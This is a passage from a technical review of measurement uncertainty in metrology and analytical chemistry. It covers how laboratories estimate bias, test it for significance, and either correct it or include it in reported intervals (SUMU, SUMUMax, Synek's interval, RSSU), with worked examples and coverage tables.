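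Thompson and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the laboratory treats a bias as real only if the estimated bias exceeds u_b multiplied by a critical factor, commonly about 2. This protects against correcting for chance variation, but it can leave a real bias in place. If the factor is 2 and the true bias is exactly 2u_b, the estimate will fall below the threshold in about half of all calibrations, and the laboratory will leave the bias uncorrected. The bias then adds an average of 2.5u_b² to the mean squared error, compared with u_b² if the laboratory always corrects and 4u_b² if it never does.

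A laboratory that decides against a correction must still include u_b in its uncertainty. Thompson and colleagues explain that when an experiment detects no bias, there may still be one, though it is probably too small for the experiment to detect. The second operator's u_c is therefore 5.6 μm with or without the correction.

They also address the complaint that correction makes results look less precise. If the relative uncertainty is 5% for the measurement of the extracted pesticide and 10% for the recovery, the corrected result has a relative uncertainty of √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11%. The uncorrected result looks more precise at 5% only because that figure leaves out the 30% of the pesticide that the laboratory failed to extract.

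### Options for an uncorrected recovery

Eurachem finds it difficult to give clear advice on a significant bias that remains uncorrected, but it passes on three options from IUPAC. The laboratory can do nothing, report the recovery separately with the uncertainties of both the result and the recovery, or include the bias in the uncertainty of the result. Reporting the recovery separately preserves the most information, because readers can correct the result themselves. If the laboratory does nothing, readers get an interval centred on a biased result.

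Thompson and colleagues give two ways of including the bias in the uncertainty. The first is to add the missing correction, b, to the expanded uncertainty. For the reading of 70 μg/kg, b is 30 μg/kg. If the expanded uncertainty would otherwise be 10 μg/kg, the result is 70 ± 40 μg/kg. They call this pessimistic and note that it departs from the Guide's principle of treating every uncertainty as a standard deviation.

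The second way follows that principle. The laboratory divides b by the critical factor from the significance test, here 2, and treats the resulting 15 μg/kg as another standard uncertainty. Combining this with the 5 μg/kg from other sources gives an expanded uncertainty of 2 × √(15² + 5²) ≈ 32 μg/kg, so the laboratory reports 70 ± 32 μg/kg. When the critical factor and the coverage factor are both 2, this method is the same as RSSU.

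Thompson and colleagues observe that in both cases the true value will probably be near one end of the interval, usually the upper end, and conclude that both methods overstate the uncertainty. If the recovery is exactly 70%, dividing by 0.7 turns 70 ± 10 μg/kg into 100 ± 14 μg/kg, so both intervals are wider than the corrected one. But the second is still too narrow to contain the true value reliably, because its upper limit is on average less than 2 μg/kg above the true value of 100 μg/kg. If readings vary around 70 μg/kg with a standard deviation of 5 μg/kg and the laboratory always uses b = 30 μg/kg, the second interval contains the true value about 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the first.

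### Revision of the Guide

The current revision work does not relax the rule. According to JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025), the committee had no plans for a comprehensive revision of the Guide, although the head of its uncertainty working group, Walter Bich, suggested republishing it later as part of a new series with technical updates. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the introduction to that series, still refers readers to the 2008 text for the basic method of combining uncertainties. The 2008 text contains the clauses on correction.

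The working group's priority in January 2026 was a new part made up of 16 worked examples, which JCGM expected to publish by July. A part on Monte Carlo methods was in draft, and most of the other planned revisions had barely begun.

The 2026 amendment extends the practice of correction. When a laboratory calculates its result from a nonlinear formula, uncertainty in the inputs can shift the result in one direction on average. In the main text of the Guide, JCGM increased the uncertainty to allow for the nonlinearity but did not correct the result for the shift. JCGM's July 2025 draft of the amendment added the missing correction to clause 4.1.4, adjusted one worked example to match, and left the clauses on known biases unchanged.

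## Estimating a bias from reference materials and recovery studies

To decide whether to correct a reading, a laboratory needs an estimate of the bias, δ̂, and the standard uncertainty of that estimate, u(δ̂), written u_b above. It gets both by comparing its results with a value more reliable than its own.

The University of Tartu's *Treatment of random and systematic effects*, part of an online course on chemical measurement, shows the benefit of calibration with the example of a 10 ml pipette. The maker guarantees the volume to within 0.03 ml, and if all volumes in that range are equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 0.017 ml. Calibration in the laboratory gave a volume of 10.006 ml, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0018 ml.

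The bias of a chemical analysis is harder to estimate because it can depend on the sample. *Uncertainty component accounting for systematic effects* (2024), from the same course, warns that the bias of a pesticide measurement in apples can differ in size and even in sign between varieties. Laboratories have four main ways to estimate it.

### Certified reference materials

A certified reference material is a substance, such as milk powder, soil or blood plasma, whose certificate gives the amount of some component and the uncertainty of that amount. The laboratory analyses the material n times, exactly as it would analyse a customer's sample, and subtracts the certified value from its average result to get the estimated bias, δ̂. Each analysis must include the sample preparation, or the comparison will not detect losses at that stage.

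The average still contains some random error, and the certified value may itself be slightly wrong. If s is the standard deviation of the individual analyses and u_ref is the standard uncertainty of the certified value, then

u(δ̂)² = s²/n + u_ref².

Koch (2010), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, gives an example in which the certified value is 11.5 and 12 analyses average 11.9. The estimated bias is +3.48%. The analyses have a standard deviation of 2.2% and the certified value has a standard uncertainty of 2.21%, so

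u(δ̂) = √(2.2²/12 + 2.21²) = 2.3%.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the certified value. With 100 analyses instead of 12, u(δ̂) would still be 2.2%, so the laboratory would reduce it more by using a reference material with a less uncertain certified value than by running more analyses.

The comparison measures the combined effect of all the errors in the procedure. If the extraction loses 10% of a substance and the instrument reads 5% high, the laboratory will find 94.5% of the certified amount and cannot separate the two errors from that figure alone. For this reason, IUPAC's *Use of the terms "recovery" and "apparent recovery" in analytical procedures* (2002) reserves "recovery" for the yield of the extraction, here 90%, and uses "apparent recovery" for the ratio of the observed value to the reference value, here 94.5%.

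Reference materials can also differ from customers' samples. Thompson and colleagues note that producers of food reference materials have to dry and finely powder them to keep them uniform and stable, which probably changes how much of a substance the laboratory can extract. In the Eurachem guide *Quantifying Uncertainty in Analytical Measurement*, Ellison and Williams (2012) advise laboratories to add uncertainty for such differences, using professional judgement if they have no data. For many combinations of substance and sample, no suitable reference material exists.

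### Recovery of an added amount

A laboratory without a reference material can add a known amount of the substance to part of a sample, which chemists call *spiking*. It analyses one portion with the addition and one without. The difference between the two results, divided by the amount added, is the recovery. The laboratory can spike the kind of sample it normally tests, which avoids the mismatch between a dried powder and fresh food.

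The weakness of a recovery study is that the added substance may be easier to extract than the substance already in the sample (the native substance). Suppose a sample contains 50 μg/kg of a pesticide and the laboratory extracts 70% of it, measuring 35 μg/kg. The laboratory then adds 100 μg/kg to a second portion. The added pesticide has had less time to bind to the food, so the laboratory extracts 80% of it and measures 115 μg/kg in total. It calculates a recovery of 80% and corrects its first result to 35/0.8 = 44 μg/kg, which is still 12.5% too low. Repeating the experiment would give about 80% every time. The formula for u(δ̂) would therefore give a small value, because neither s nor the uncertainty of the added amount reflects the difference in binding.

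Spiking can even miss a loss entirely. Thompson and colleagues mention that surfaces may irreversibly adsorb some of the substance until the available sites are full. If the surfaces hold the equivalent of 2 μg/kg, the laboratory measures 8 μg/kg in a sample that contains 10 μg/kg. After adding 100 μg/kg, it measures 108 μg/kg. The apparent recovery of the addition is 100%, although a fifth of the native substance has been lost.

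A version of the substance made with a different isotope is a better stand-in, since it is chemically almost identical and a mass spectrometer can tell the two apart. But it too must mix fully with the native substance. Strong reagents can make this happen for trace metals in organic matter by destroying the surrounding material and turning all the metal into simple ions, but they might also destroy a pesticide. Some laboratories instead add a related compound, called an internal standard, to cover many substances at once, though Thompson and colleagues warn that this can bias the estimated recovery in either direction.

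Ellison and Williams suggest ways to allow for the difference between added and native substances. A laboratory can spike a certified reference material and compare the recovery of the added substance with the result for the certified content. It can also study an extreme case, such as oyster tissue, which tends to carry some elements out of solution along with calcium, and use the recovery as the worst value in an assumed range.

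### Reference methods and proficiency tests

The most direct approach is to analyse the same real samples by the routine method and by a more accurate reference method. The bias is the average difference between the two sets of results, and it applies to the kind of sample the laboratory cares about. Thompson and colleagues describe the ideal version as a thought experiment, in which a laboratory uses a completely unbiased method on a large set of samples covering every relevant material and concentration. Routine laboratories can rarely find a suitable reference method, let alone make that many comparisons.

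Proficiency tests are much easier to find. An organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories and gives each one the difference between its result and an assigned value, usually a consensus of the participants. After removing outliers, a laboratory can estimate the standard uncertainty of the consensus as s/√n, where s is now the standard deviation of the results from the n participants. If the results from 25 laboratories have a standard deviation of 10%, the consensus has a standard uncertainty of 2%.

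The University of Tartu course teaches that consensus values have low reliability and are likely to make the estimated uncertainty from bias too large. But Ellison and Williams consider them good enough for most practical purposes, because large biases in consensus values are fairly rare and a laboratory takes part in many rounds over the years. They add that the test materials may resemble routine samples more closely than certified reference materials do.

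The course's warning applies to random errors in the consensus. A bias that most participants share has the opposite effect, because it can hide a laboratory's own bias. If they all use an extraction that loses 20%, the consensus is 20% low, and a laboratory with the same loss appears to have no bias. Adding participants reduces s/√n but does not remove the shared bias.

### The Nordtest formula

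Since the bias varies between materials, a laboratory should preferably test several. Many laboratories combine the results with a formula from Nordtest, a Nordic body for test methods. Magnusson, Näykki and colleagues (2017), in *Handbok för beräkning av mätosäkerhet vid miljölaboratorier*, the Swedish edition of its handbook for environmental laboratories, aim to let laboratories calculate uncertainty mainly from quality control and validation data they already have. The formula is

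u(bias) = √(RMS² + u_ref²),

where RMS is the root mean square of the individual biases and u_ref is the root mean square of the standard uncertainties of the reference values. The laboratory then combines u(bias) with the long-term scatter of its own results, u(R_w), by taking the square root of the sum of the squares.

Koch adds two more reference materials to the earlier example, with biases of −0.9% and +2.4%. The RMS of the three biases is 2.5%, the average uncertainty of the certified values is 1.9%, and u(bias) is 3.1%. If the laboratory has only one material, the formula becomes

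u(bias) = √(δ̂² + s²/n + u_ref²),

which for Koch's first material gives √(3.48² + 2.3²) = 4.2%.

The last two terms are u(δ̂)², so this version adds the squared bias to the squared uncertainty that would remain after a correction. A laboratory that uses it leaves the bias in the result and treats it as another standard uncertainty, a scheme known as RSSuc. The formula also counts some errors twice, because δ̂² exceeds δ² by u(δ̂)² on average and the formula then adds u(δ̂)² again. If the method has no bias, the root-mean-square u(bias) is about 41% larger than u(δ̂). More replicate analyses reduce the part of this excess that comes from random error.

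Squaring also discards the signs of the biases. An exercise in the University of Tartu's *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* concerns a laboratory that measures protein in two reference materials:

| Material | Certified value (g/100 g) | Laboratory's result (g/100 g) | Bias (g/100 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 26.3 | 26.9 | +0.6 |
| Cheese | 26.3 | 27.2 | +0.9 |
| Ham | 19.6 | 20.1 | +0.5 |
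| Ham | 19.6 | 20.4 | +0.8 |

The RMS is 0.72 g/100 g. With standard uncertainties of 0.35 for the cheese and 0.30 for the ham, u(bias) is 0.79. All four biases are positive and average +0.70, but u(bias) would be the same if two of them were negative. Subtracting 0.70 from every result would leave an uncertainty from bias of about 0.25 g/100 g, if the errors in the two certified values are independent and the bias is the same in other foods. Two foods are weak evidence that the bias is the same in others, but they suggest that this laboratory should look for a cause before relying on the formula.

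### Testing whether a bias is significant

In the significance test described earlier, a laboratory compares the ratio

t = |δ̂|/u(δ̂)

with a critical value, which is about 2 for large studies and higher for small ones. In Koch's first example, t is 3.48/2.3 = 1.5, so a bias of +3.48% does not count as significant.

This result is weak evidence about whether the bias is real. A small or noisy study has a large u(δ̂), so even a large bias can give a small t. Ellison and Williams compare two methods for measuring selenium, with five analyses by each. The method under test averages 5.40 mg/kg with a standard deviation of 1.47 mg/kg, and the reference method averages 4.76 mg/kg with a standard deviation of 2.75 mg/kg. The difference is 0.64 mg/kg with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 mg/kg, so t is 0.46, far below the critical value of 2.3.

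The difference would have reached that critical value only at 3.2 mg/kg, about two thirds of the reference method's result for selenium. If the scatter stayed the same, the laboratory would need nearly 80 analyses by each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 1 mg/kg.

Like Thompson and colleagues, Ellison and Williams still include the uncertainty of the bias estimate, here 1.4 mg/kg, in the uncertainty of later results. They do the same when a laboratory checks a single step of a method. In their example, shortening an extraction by an hour changed the result by 0.1 mg/L. The change was not significant, but the laboratory still includes its standard uncertainty of 0.12 mg/L.

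### Simulations of undetected bias

Including u(δ̂) is not always enough, because the undetected bias may be larger than u(δ̂). In *Should non-significant bias be included in the uncertainty budget?*, Maroto, Boqué and Riu (2002) used Monte Carlo simulation to study this problem. They gave simulated methods a known bias, then simulated the laboratory's check for bias and its subsequent routine results. They concluded that a laboratory should include a non-significant bias in the uncertainty budget if the uncertainty of the bias is at least 30% of the overall uncertainty.

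Maroto, Boqué and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of non-significant proportional bias in the final measurement uncertainty*, repeated this work for a bias that grows with concentration, which the laboratory estimates as an apparent recovery. They found that the stated uncertainty could be too small when the bias contributed more than 20% of the overall uncertainty, and that the problem was especially serious above 50%.

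The coverage formula gives similar results in a simple case. Take the earlier case of a true bias of 2u(δ̂), which the significance test misses about half the time. The laboratory leaves the bias in, includes u(δ̂) in u_c, and reports ±2u_c:

| u(δ̂) as a share of u_c | Coverage | True value beyond the limit on the exposed side |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.2% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 87.6% | 12.4% |

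Even at a share of 20%, where coverage is barely below the nominal 95.4%, the risk on the exposed side is more than double the nominal 2.3%.

The doctoral thesis *Incertidumbre en métodos analíticos de rutina* (Maroto Sánchez, 2003) recommends keeping the share below 30% by analysing reference samples at least ten times and choosing references with a lower uncertainty. Ten analyses is close to the minimum needed. If a routine result is a single analysis with the same standard deviation s, and the reference value has no uncertainty, the share is 1/√(n + 1), or about 30% for n = 10. Any uncertainty in the reference value raises it. In Koch's first example the share would be 72% despite the 12 analyses, so an undetected bias could seriously affect the results.

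### Bias within a single run

All these calculations assume that later work has the same bias as the study. But chemists usually analyse samples in batches, called runs, and each run may have a new calibration or fresh reagents. The IUPAC Gold Book defines *run bias* as the part of the bias due to systematic effects within a single run. The other parts are laboratory bias, from the way a laboratory carries out the procedure, and the bias of the procedure itself. Ten analyses of a reference material in one run all share that run's bias, so s²/n does not include it.

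Chemists have disagreed about whether each run needs its own check for bias. In a 2005 simulation study, *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*, O'Donnell and Hibbert favoured always correcting for the estimated bias. Kadis asked in the title of a comment on the study, "Do we really need to account for run bias". O'Donnell and Hibbert (2007) replied that the answer was "unequivocally" yes, because the Guide requires a correction for every recognised systematic effect. They defended an uncertainty that combines within-run scatter with the uncertainty of the bias estimate, and called the result realistic rather than "safe".

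The Nordtest approach, by contrast, treats run bias as scatter instead of as an error to correct. As the University of Tartu course explains, u(bias) covers only long-term bias, from the procedure and the laboratory. Effects that last for a day are part of u(R_w), because they vary from day to day and look random over a long period.

Suppose the scatter within a run is 1% and run biases vary with a standard deviation of 2%. A laboratory that treats run bias as scatter has a standard uncertainty of √(1² + 2²) = 2.2%, and its interval is ±4.5% before any allowance for long-term bias. If the laboratory instead analyses a reference material (u_ref = 0.5%) four times in every run and corrects the results, the standard uncertainty is √(1² + 1²/4 + 0.5²) = 1.2% and the interval is ±2.4%.

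The wider interval has the right coverage on average over many runs, but not within each one. In a run with a bias of +4%, it contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and a customer whose samples are all in that run gets results that are all biased high. Checking every run avoids this but requires extra analyses. It can also make results less accurate. If run biases vary by only 0.5%, a correction based on one reference analysis per run removes an error of 0.5% but adds one of at least 1%.

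Laboratories therefore need to measure how much bias varies between runs. O'Donnell and Hibbert (2013), in *A study of the conditions of measurement required to evaluate bias*, used six rounds of a proficiency test for creatinine, a waste product from muscle, in urine. Each laboratory received the same sample twice without knowing it. These blind duplicates show the scatter within a run, and comparing rounds separates a laboratory's persistent bias from the bias of each run. They found both kinds of bias and concluded that laboratories should determine bias in every run, because a figure for the laboratory as a whole misses part of it. The run bias in this test is evidence against applying one fixed correction to every run. It is weaker evidence against the Nordtest approach, which includes run bias in u(R_w) as long as the laboratory collects its quality control data over many runs.

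## Adding the bias linearly to the expanded uncertainty

A laboratory that has estimated a bias but decided not to correct it needs a rule for widening the uncertainty interval. The simplest rules add the bias to the expanded uncertainty. The laboratory can add the signed bias, which lengthens one side of the interval and shortens the other, or add the absolute value of the bias to both sides.

### The SUMU method

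Phillips and colleagues started from five properties that they wanted any such rule to have:

1. The stated uncertainty is at least as large as it would be after a correction, but not excessively larger.
2. If the laboratory does correct the bias, the rule gives the same result as the Guide.
3. For any coverage factor and any size of bias, coverage is at least as high as it would be after a correction.
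4. Other people can use both the uncertainty and the bias as components in their own calculations.
5. The rule is simple and cheap to apply.

NIST repeats the list in its handbook, without the warning against excess.

The rule that Phillips and colleagues proposed, SUMU, sets the distances from the reading to the upper and lower limits separately:

U₊ = k·u_c − δ

U₋ = k·u_c + δ

If either distance is negative, the laboratory sets it to zero. Two years later, Phillips, Eberhardt and Estler presented the method again at a conference for standards laboratories, in *Measurement Uncertainty and Uncorrected Bias* (1999).

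The inspection machine from the earlier sections has a u_c of 5.3 μm and a bias of −4.0 μm. With k = 2, U₊ is 10.6 + 4.0 = 14.6 μm and U₋ is 10.6 − 4.0 = 6.6 μm, so the operator reports the reading with an uncertainty of +14.6/−6.6 μm. The upper uncertainty is larger because the machine reads low.

Apart from the rule about negative distances, this is just the interval that a correction would give. The corrected reading is y − δ, and its interval is

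y − δ − U ≤ Y ≤ y − δ + U,

where U = k·u_c. Grouping the terms around the uncorrected reading gives

y − (U + δ) ≤ Y ≤ y + (U − δ).

Suppose the machine reads 100.0000 mm. An operator who corrects the reading reports 100.0040 ± 0.0106 mm, which runs from 99.9934 to 100.0146 mm. An operator who uses SUMU reports 100.0000 mm with an uncertainty of +0.0146/−0.0066 mm, which has the same limits.

SUMU meets the first of the five requirements only if "uncertainty" means the full width of the interval, which is 21.2 μm with or without a correction. The lower arm alone is 6.6 μm, shorter than the 10.6 μm the operator would state after a correction.

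### Biases larger than the expanded uncertainty

If the bias is larger than k·u_c, both limits of the corrected interval lie on the same side of the uncorrected reading. This happens with the position indicators that read 0.5% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.1% between indicators. With k = 2, U₋ is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7% and U₊ is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3%. The negative U₊ means the upper limit is 0.3% below the reading.

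Phillips and colleagues thought that negative distances might confuse people, especially in diagrams of acceptance limits, so they set U₊ to zero when it would otherwise be negative. This makes the uncertainty +0/−0.7%. The interval then extends up to the reading and is 0.7% wide instead of 0.4%. The extra width covers values that the manufacturer has good reason to think are wrong, since hardly any of the indicators read less than 0.3% too high.

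### Several biases

When a measurement has more than one uncorrected bias, the laboratory adds the biases with their signs and combines their uncertainties as the square root of the sum of the squares.

Phillips and colleagues illustrate this by adding a temperature effect to the inspection machine. Lengths are normally stated for 20 °C, but the factory floor ranges from 20 °C to 30 °C. The part expands 13 μm per metre per degree more than the machine's scale, so at the average of 25 °C a 100 mm part reads 13 × 5 × 0.1 = 6.5 μm too long. The temperature variation contributes a standard uncertainty of 3.8 μm and everything else contributes 7.0 μm, which makes u_c 8.0 μm. With the 6.5 μm error as the only bias, the expanded uncertainty is +9.4/−22.4 μm.

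The 6.5 μm is an average over the temperature range, so coverage varies with temperature, as it does when a laboratory applies one average correction to a whole range. If the other errors are normally distributed, the interval contains the true length about 98% of the time at 25 °C, but only about 91% of the time at 20 °C or 30 °C.

Combining the two effects gives

δ = −4.0 + 6.5 = +2.5 μm

u_c = √(5.3² + 8.0²) = 9.6 μm

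and an uncertainty of +16.7/−21.7 μm. If the operator ignored the signs, the total bias would be 10.5 μm, more than four times too large.

Two bias estimates can also overlap. In another example, an accessory makes the machine read another 2.0 μm low, but the original −4.0 μm already includes between 30% and 50% of that. To avoid counting the overlap twice, the operator takes off the midpoint, 40%, and adds only −1.2 μm, which brings the total to +1.3 μm. The overlap could differ from the midpoint by up to 0.2 μm (10% of 2.0 μm) in either direction. If all values in that range are equally likely, this gives a standard uncertainty of 0.2/√3 = 0.12 μm, which hardly affects the u_c of 9.7 μm. The final uncertainty is +18.1/−20.7 μm.

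### Why the bias and u_c need separate reporting

These calculations use the biases and standard uncertainties, not the finished intervals, so Phillips and colleagues want a complete statement to give u_c, the signed bias, and the expanded uncertainty.

A customer who has only +14.6/−6.6 μm, and knows that k is 2, can still recover both u_c and the size of the bias. Half the sum of the two arms is 10.6 μm, which equals 2u_c, and half their difference is 4.0 μm, the size of the bias. This no longer works once the laboratory has replaced a negative arm with zero. An uncertainty of +0/−0.7% could come from a bias of 0.5% with a standard uncertainty of 0.1%, or from a bias of 0.6% with a standard uncertainty of 0.05%. The customer also cannot recover the bias from a symmetric figure such as ±14.6 μm.

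Readers also need the separate figures to change the coverage factor. With k = 1, the inspection machine's uncertainty is +9.3/−1.3 μm. Doubling both values gives +18.6/−2.6 μm instead of the correct +14.6/−6.6 μm, because it doubles the bias as well as u_c. The doubled interval is as wide as the correct one, but it is centred 4 μm too high and its coverage is only 89%.

### Coverage of SUMU

The coverage formula from the first section is

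coverage = Φ((U₋ − δ)/u_c) − Φ((−U₊ − δ)/u_c).

When the bias δ is smaller than k·u_c, U₋ − δ equals k·u_c and −U₊ − δ equals −k·u_c. The bias cancels, so the coverage is Φ(k) − Φ(−k), which is 95.4% for k = 2.

For a larger bias, take an instrument that reads low, with δ = −r·u_c. U₋ is now zero, so the first term becomes Φ(r) and

coverage = Φ(r) − Φ(−k).

With k = 2, the coverage probability is 95.4% at r = 2, 97.1% at r = 2.5 and 97.6% at r = 3. It approaches 97.7% as r increases, because the chance that the true value lies beyond one limit stays at 2.3% while the chance that it lies beyond the other approaches zero.

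The percentages assume a normal distribution, but the third requirement does not depend on one. Phillips and colleagues point out that the SUMU interval always contains the whole corrected interval, so its coverage is at least as high as the corrected interval's, whatever the shape of the distribution.

### Symmetric addition: SUMUMax

Many laboratories want a single figure after the ± sign. The obvious choice is to use the longer of the two SUMU arms on both sides:

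U = k·u_c + |δ|.

This is SUMUMax, and it gives ±14.6 μm for the inspection machine. Phillips and colleagues mention it only in a parenthesis and dismiss it because it leads factories to reject more parts with no economic benefit.

Suppose a part is specified as 100 mm ± 40 μm, and the factory accepts it only if the whole uncertainty interval lies within the specification. With SUMU, the factory accepts readings from 33.4 μm below 100 mm to 25.4 μm above, a range as wide as with corrected readings (58.8 μm). With SUMUMax, it accepts readings within 25.4 μm of 100 mm, a range of 50.8 μm. A part that is 28 μm too short is well within the specification, but the machine measures it as 32 μm too short on average. At that reading, the factory accepts the part under SUMU and rejects it under SUMUMax.

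With both arms equal to (k + r)·u_c, the coverage formula becomes

coverage = Φ(k + 2r) − Φ(−k).

For k = 2, coverage rises from 95.4% with no bias to 97.1% at r = 0.25 and 97.6% at r = 0.5, then levels off at 97.7%. The coverage of SUMUMax therefore stays between the nominal level and 2.3 percentage points above it. The excess is small even when the bias makes the interval much wider, because most of the added width is on the side where the true value hardly ever lies.

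O'Donnell and Hibbert compared SUMUMax with other methods in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*. They ran 125,000 simulated iterations covering a range of biases and counted how often the result and its expanded uncertainty contained the true value. Of the methods that enlarge the uncertainty, SUMUMax did best when the bias was significant. Always correcting for the bias, which they favoured, did better still at every size of bias.

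Calibration laboratories use the same sum under other names. *Calibration Guide No. 18* (2015), on weighing instruments, comes from EURAMET, the association of Europe's national metrology institutes. It lets a laboratory and its client agree on a "global uncertainty" that includes the instrument's error, so that the client can use the readings without correcting them. The guide lists six formulas, three that square the error and three that add it, and notes that laboratories often start from k·u + |E|, where E is the error at the load in question. EURAMET describes an error not centred on zero as a one-sided contribution that such formulas can treat only approximately. It also calls for coverage of at least 95% over the whole weighing range, which SUMUMax provides.

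*Calibration of Pressure Gauges* (2014), from the German calibration service DKD, defines a similar quantity, the "error span", as the expanded uncertainty with k = 2 plus the size of the systematic deviation. A laboratory can confirm that a gauge conforms to its specification if the error spans lie within the specified limits. This is a sensible use of SUMUMax, because the laboratory only has to show that the error is not too large in either direction.

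DKD also assigns the error span a rectangular distribution, which is harder to justify because it treats all errors within the span as equally likely. For the inspection machine, a span of ±14.6 μm would give a standard uncertainty of 14.6/√3 = 8.4 μm, but the root-mean-square error of the readings is only 6.4 μm, even without a correction. The rectangular distribution also has an average error of zero, although the machine reads 4.0 μm low.

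### Synek's exact symmetric interval

SUMUMax gives slightly more coverage than required, so a symmetric interval can be somewhat narrower. Synek (2005), in *Attempts to include uncorrected bias in the measurement uncertainty*, proposed a symmetric interval with half-width Ue that has exactly the required coverage.

Ue follows from the coverage formula. If both arms are m·u_c long and coverage has to be 95%, then

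Φ(m + r) − Φ(r − m) = 0.95.

No simple expression gives m, but a computer can find it easily by trial and error. With no bias, m is 1.96, the usual factor for exactly 95%. As the bias grows, the true value almost never lies beyond the limit on the unexposed side, and the first term approaches 1. The equation then reduces to Φ(r − m) = 0.05, which gives m = r + 1.645, or

Ue ≈ |δ| + 1.645u_c.

The multiplier falls from 1.96 to 1.645 because nearly all of the 5% of misses now fall on one side of the interval. The approximation is already accurate to within 0.002u_c when the bias equals u_c. It should not be used for very small biases, since it gives only 90% coverage when the bias is zero.

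For the inspection machine, Ue is 12.7 μm. SUMUMax with the same nominal coverage of exactly 95% gives 14.3 μm.

The following table compares the full widths of the intervals, in multiples of u_c. All the methods have a nominal coverage of exactly 95%, so k is 1.96 for SUMU and SUMUMax.

| Bias ratio r | Corrected reading | SUMU | Ue | SUMUMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
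| 0.5 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 4.36 | 4.92 |
| 1 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 5.29 | 5.92 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 3.96 | 7.29 | 7.92 |
| 4 | 3.92 | 5.96 | 11.29 | 11.92 |

Synek found the new intervals narrower than those of the other symmetric methods with enough coverage. But they are never more than about 0.63u_c narrower than the SUMUMax intervals, however large the bias. Symmetry adds much more width than that, because the upper limit has to be far enough above the reading to allow for the bias, and the interval then extends just as far below the reading, where no allowance is necessary. At r = 2, Ue is still 84% wider than SUMU.

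Ue is also less robust than SUMUMax. The SUMUMax interval contains the corrected interval, so its coverage is at least as high for any distribution. Ue is exact only if the errors follow the distribution in the equation, and its limit on the exposed side is closer to the reading than the corrected interval's limit.

### Is SUMU a correction under another name?

An operator who reports +14.6/−6.6 μm has already used the estimated bias to shift both limits by 4.0 μm, so the midpoint of the interval is the corrected reading. It may seem odd to leave the reported reading uncorrected. *Bias in analytical chemistry* (Frenkel, Farrance and Badrick, 2019) reviewed several procedures for including an uncorrected bias and concluded that laboratories should correct the bias wherever possible.

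For biases smaller than k·u_c, the objection is mathematically right. Synek regarded this as a merit, writing that the asymmetric method "seems to be the best" because its intervals are the same as those obtained after a correction. Synek also suggested that laboratories rarely use the method because its intervals are not symmetric. Whether SUMU has any advantage over a correction depends on why the laboratory did not correct the reading.

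If cost is the reason for not correcting the bias, SUMU has an advantage, because the factory calculates the two arms once and uses them for every reading. Phillips and colleagues note that someone who can't access an instrument's software may still be able to set its upper and lower acceptance limits. Moving those limits has the same effect on which parts pass as correcting every reading.

If the rules forbid correcting the result, SUMU helps only people who look at the interval. In *Uncertainty in How to Calculate Measurement Uncertainty*, Westgard (2021) argues that medical laboratories should correct the interval even where correcting the result is taboo. In one of his examples, the true value is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the bias is +20, so the laboratory reports 120 with an interval from 80.4 to 119.6. The reported result lies just outside its own interval because Westgard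 does not replace negative arms with zero. SUMUMax would keep the result inside the interval, but the interval would be wider, from 80.4 to 159.6.

A doctor who reads only the result gets no benefit from either interval. For the blood pressure reading of 136 mmHg with a bias of −5.7 mmHg, if k·u_c is 8 mmHg, the SUMU interval runs from 133.7 to 149.7 mmHg, and its midpoint is above the 140 mmHg limit. But if the doctor compares 136 with 140, the patient still goes undiagnosed, so in this case SUMU corrects too little.

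If the laboratory does not trust its estimate of the bias, SUMU has no advantage over a correction, because it relies just as heavily on the estimate. Suppose a repair removes the inspection machine's bias, but the operator goes on reporting +14.6/−6.6 μm. Coverage falls to 89%, the same as if the operator had ignored a real bias of −4.0 μm. The SUMUMax interval of ±14.6 μm would have 99.4% coverage after the repair. It keeps at least the nominal coverage as long as the true bias is no larger in magnitude than the estimate. Phillips and colleagues did not consider this benefit of the extra width when they dismissed the symmetric version. The benefit matters for the biases that NIST would leave uncorrected because they are not repeatable.

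If a laboratory is confident of the sign of the bias but not its size, it can add |δ| to k·u_c on the side toward which a correction would move the result and leave the other side at k·u_c. For the inspection machine, this gives +14.6/−10.6 μm, which is 4.0 μm narrower than the SUMUMax interval. The interval has at least the nominal coverage for any true bias between −4.0 μm and zero.

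## Combining the bias in quadrature or treating it as random

Instead of adding the bias, a laboratory can square it and put it under the same square root as the other sources of uncertainty. Phillips and colleagues wrote their guidelines partly because they had seen factories do this while trying to follow the Guide.

### Why squaring looks natural

The Guide combines all uncertainty components as variances, whether they come from random or systematic effects. *Corrections and input quantities in GUM-compliant models* (Pavese, 2012) quotes the clause under which components from random effects and from corrections are treated "in exactly the same way". A reader could easily take this as permission to enter an uncorrected bias as one more component.

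But the clause is about the uncertainty of a correction, not the size of the bias. For the inspection machine, that uncertainty is 1.7 μm. A standard deviation describes the error left after a correction well because that error has an expected value of zero, whereas the uncorrected bias has an expected value of −4.0 μm.

Squaring a known bias amounts to replacing it with an imaginary random error that has a mean of zero. If the standard deviation of that error is c times the size of the bias, the expanded uncertainty with k = 2 is

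U = 2√(u_c² + c²δ²).

Three common schemes differ only in their value of c:

| Scheme | c | How the laboratory interprets the size of the bias | U with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSSU | 0.50 | Two standard deviations of a random error | √(4u_c² + δ²) |
| Rectangular | 0.58 | The largest possible error, with all smaller errors equally likely | 2√(u_c² + δ²/3) |
| RSSuc | 1 | One standard deviation of a random error | 2√(u_c² + δ²) |

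If the biases of many instruments really were draws from a normal distribution with this standard deviation, the intervals would contain the true value 95.4% of the time on average. For a fixed bias, the coverage formula gives

coverage = Φ(m + r) − Φ(r − m), with m = 2√(1 + c²r²).

| Bias ratio r | RSSU | Rectangular | RSSuc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
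| 1 | 89.1% | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 72.8% | 84.1% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 68.2% | 84.9% | over 99.9% |
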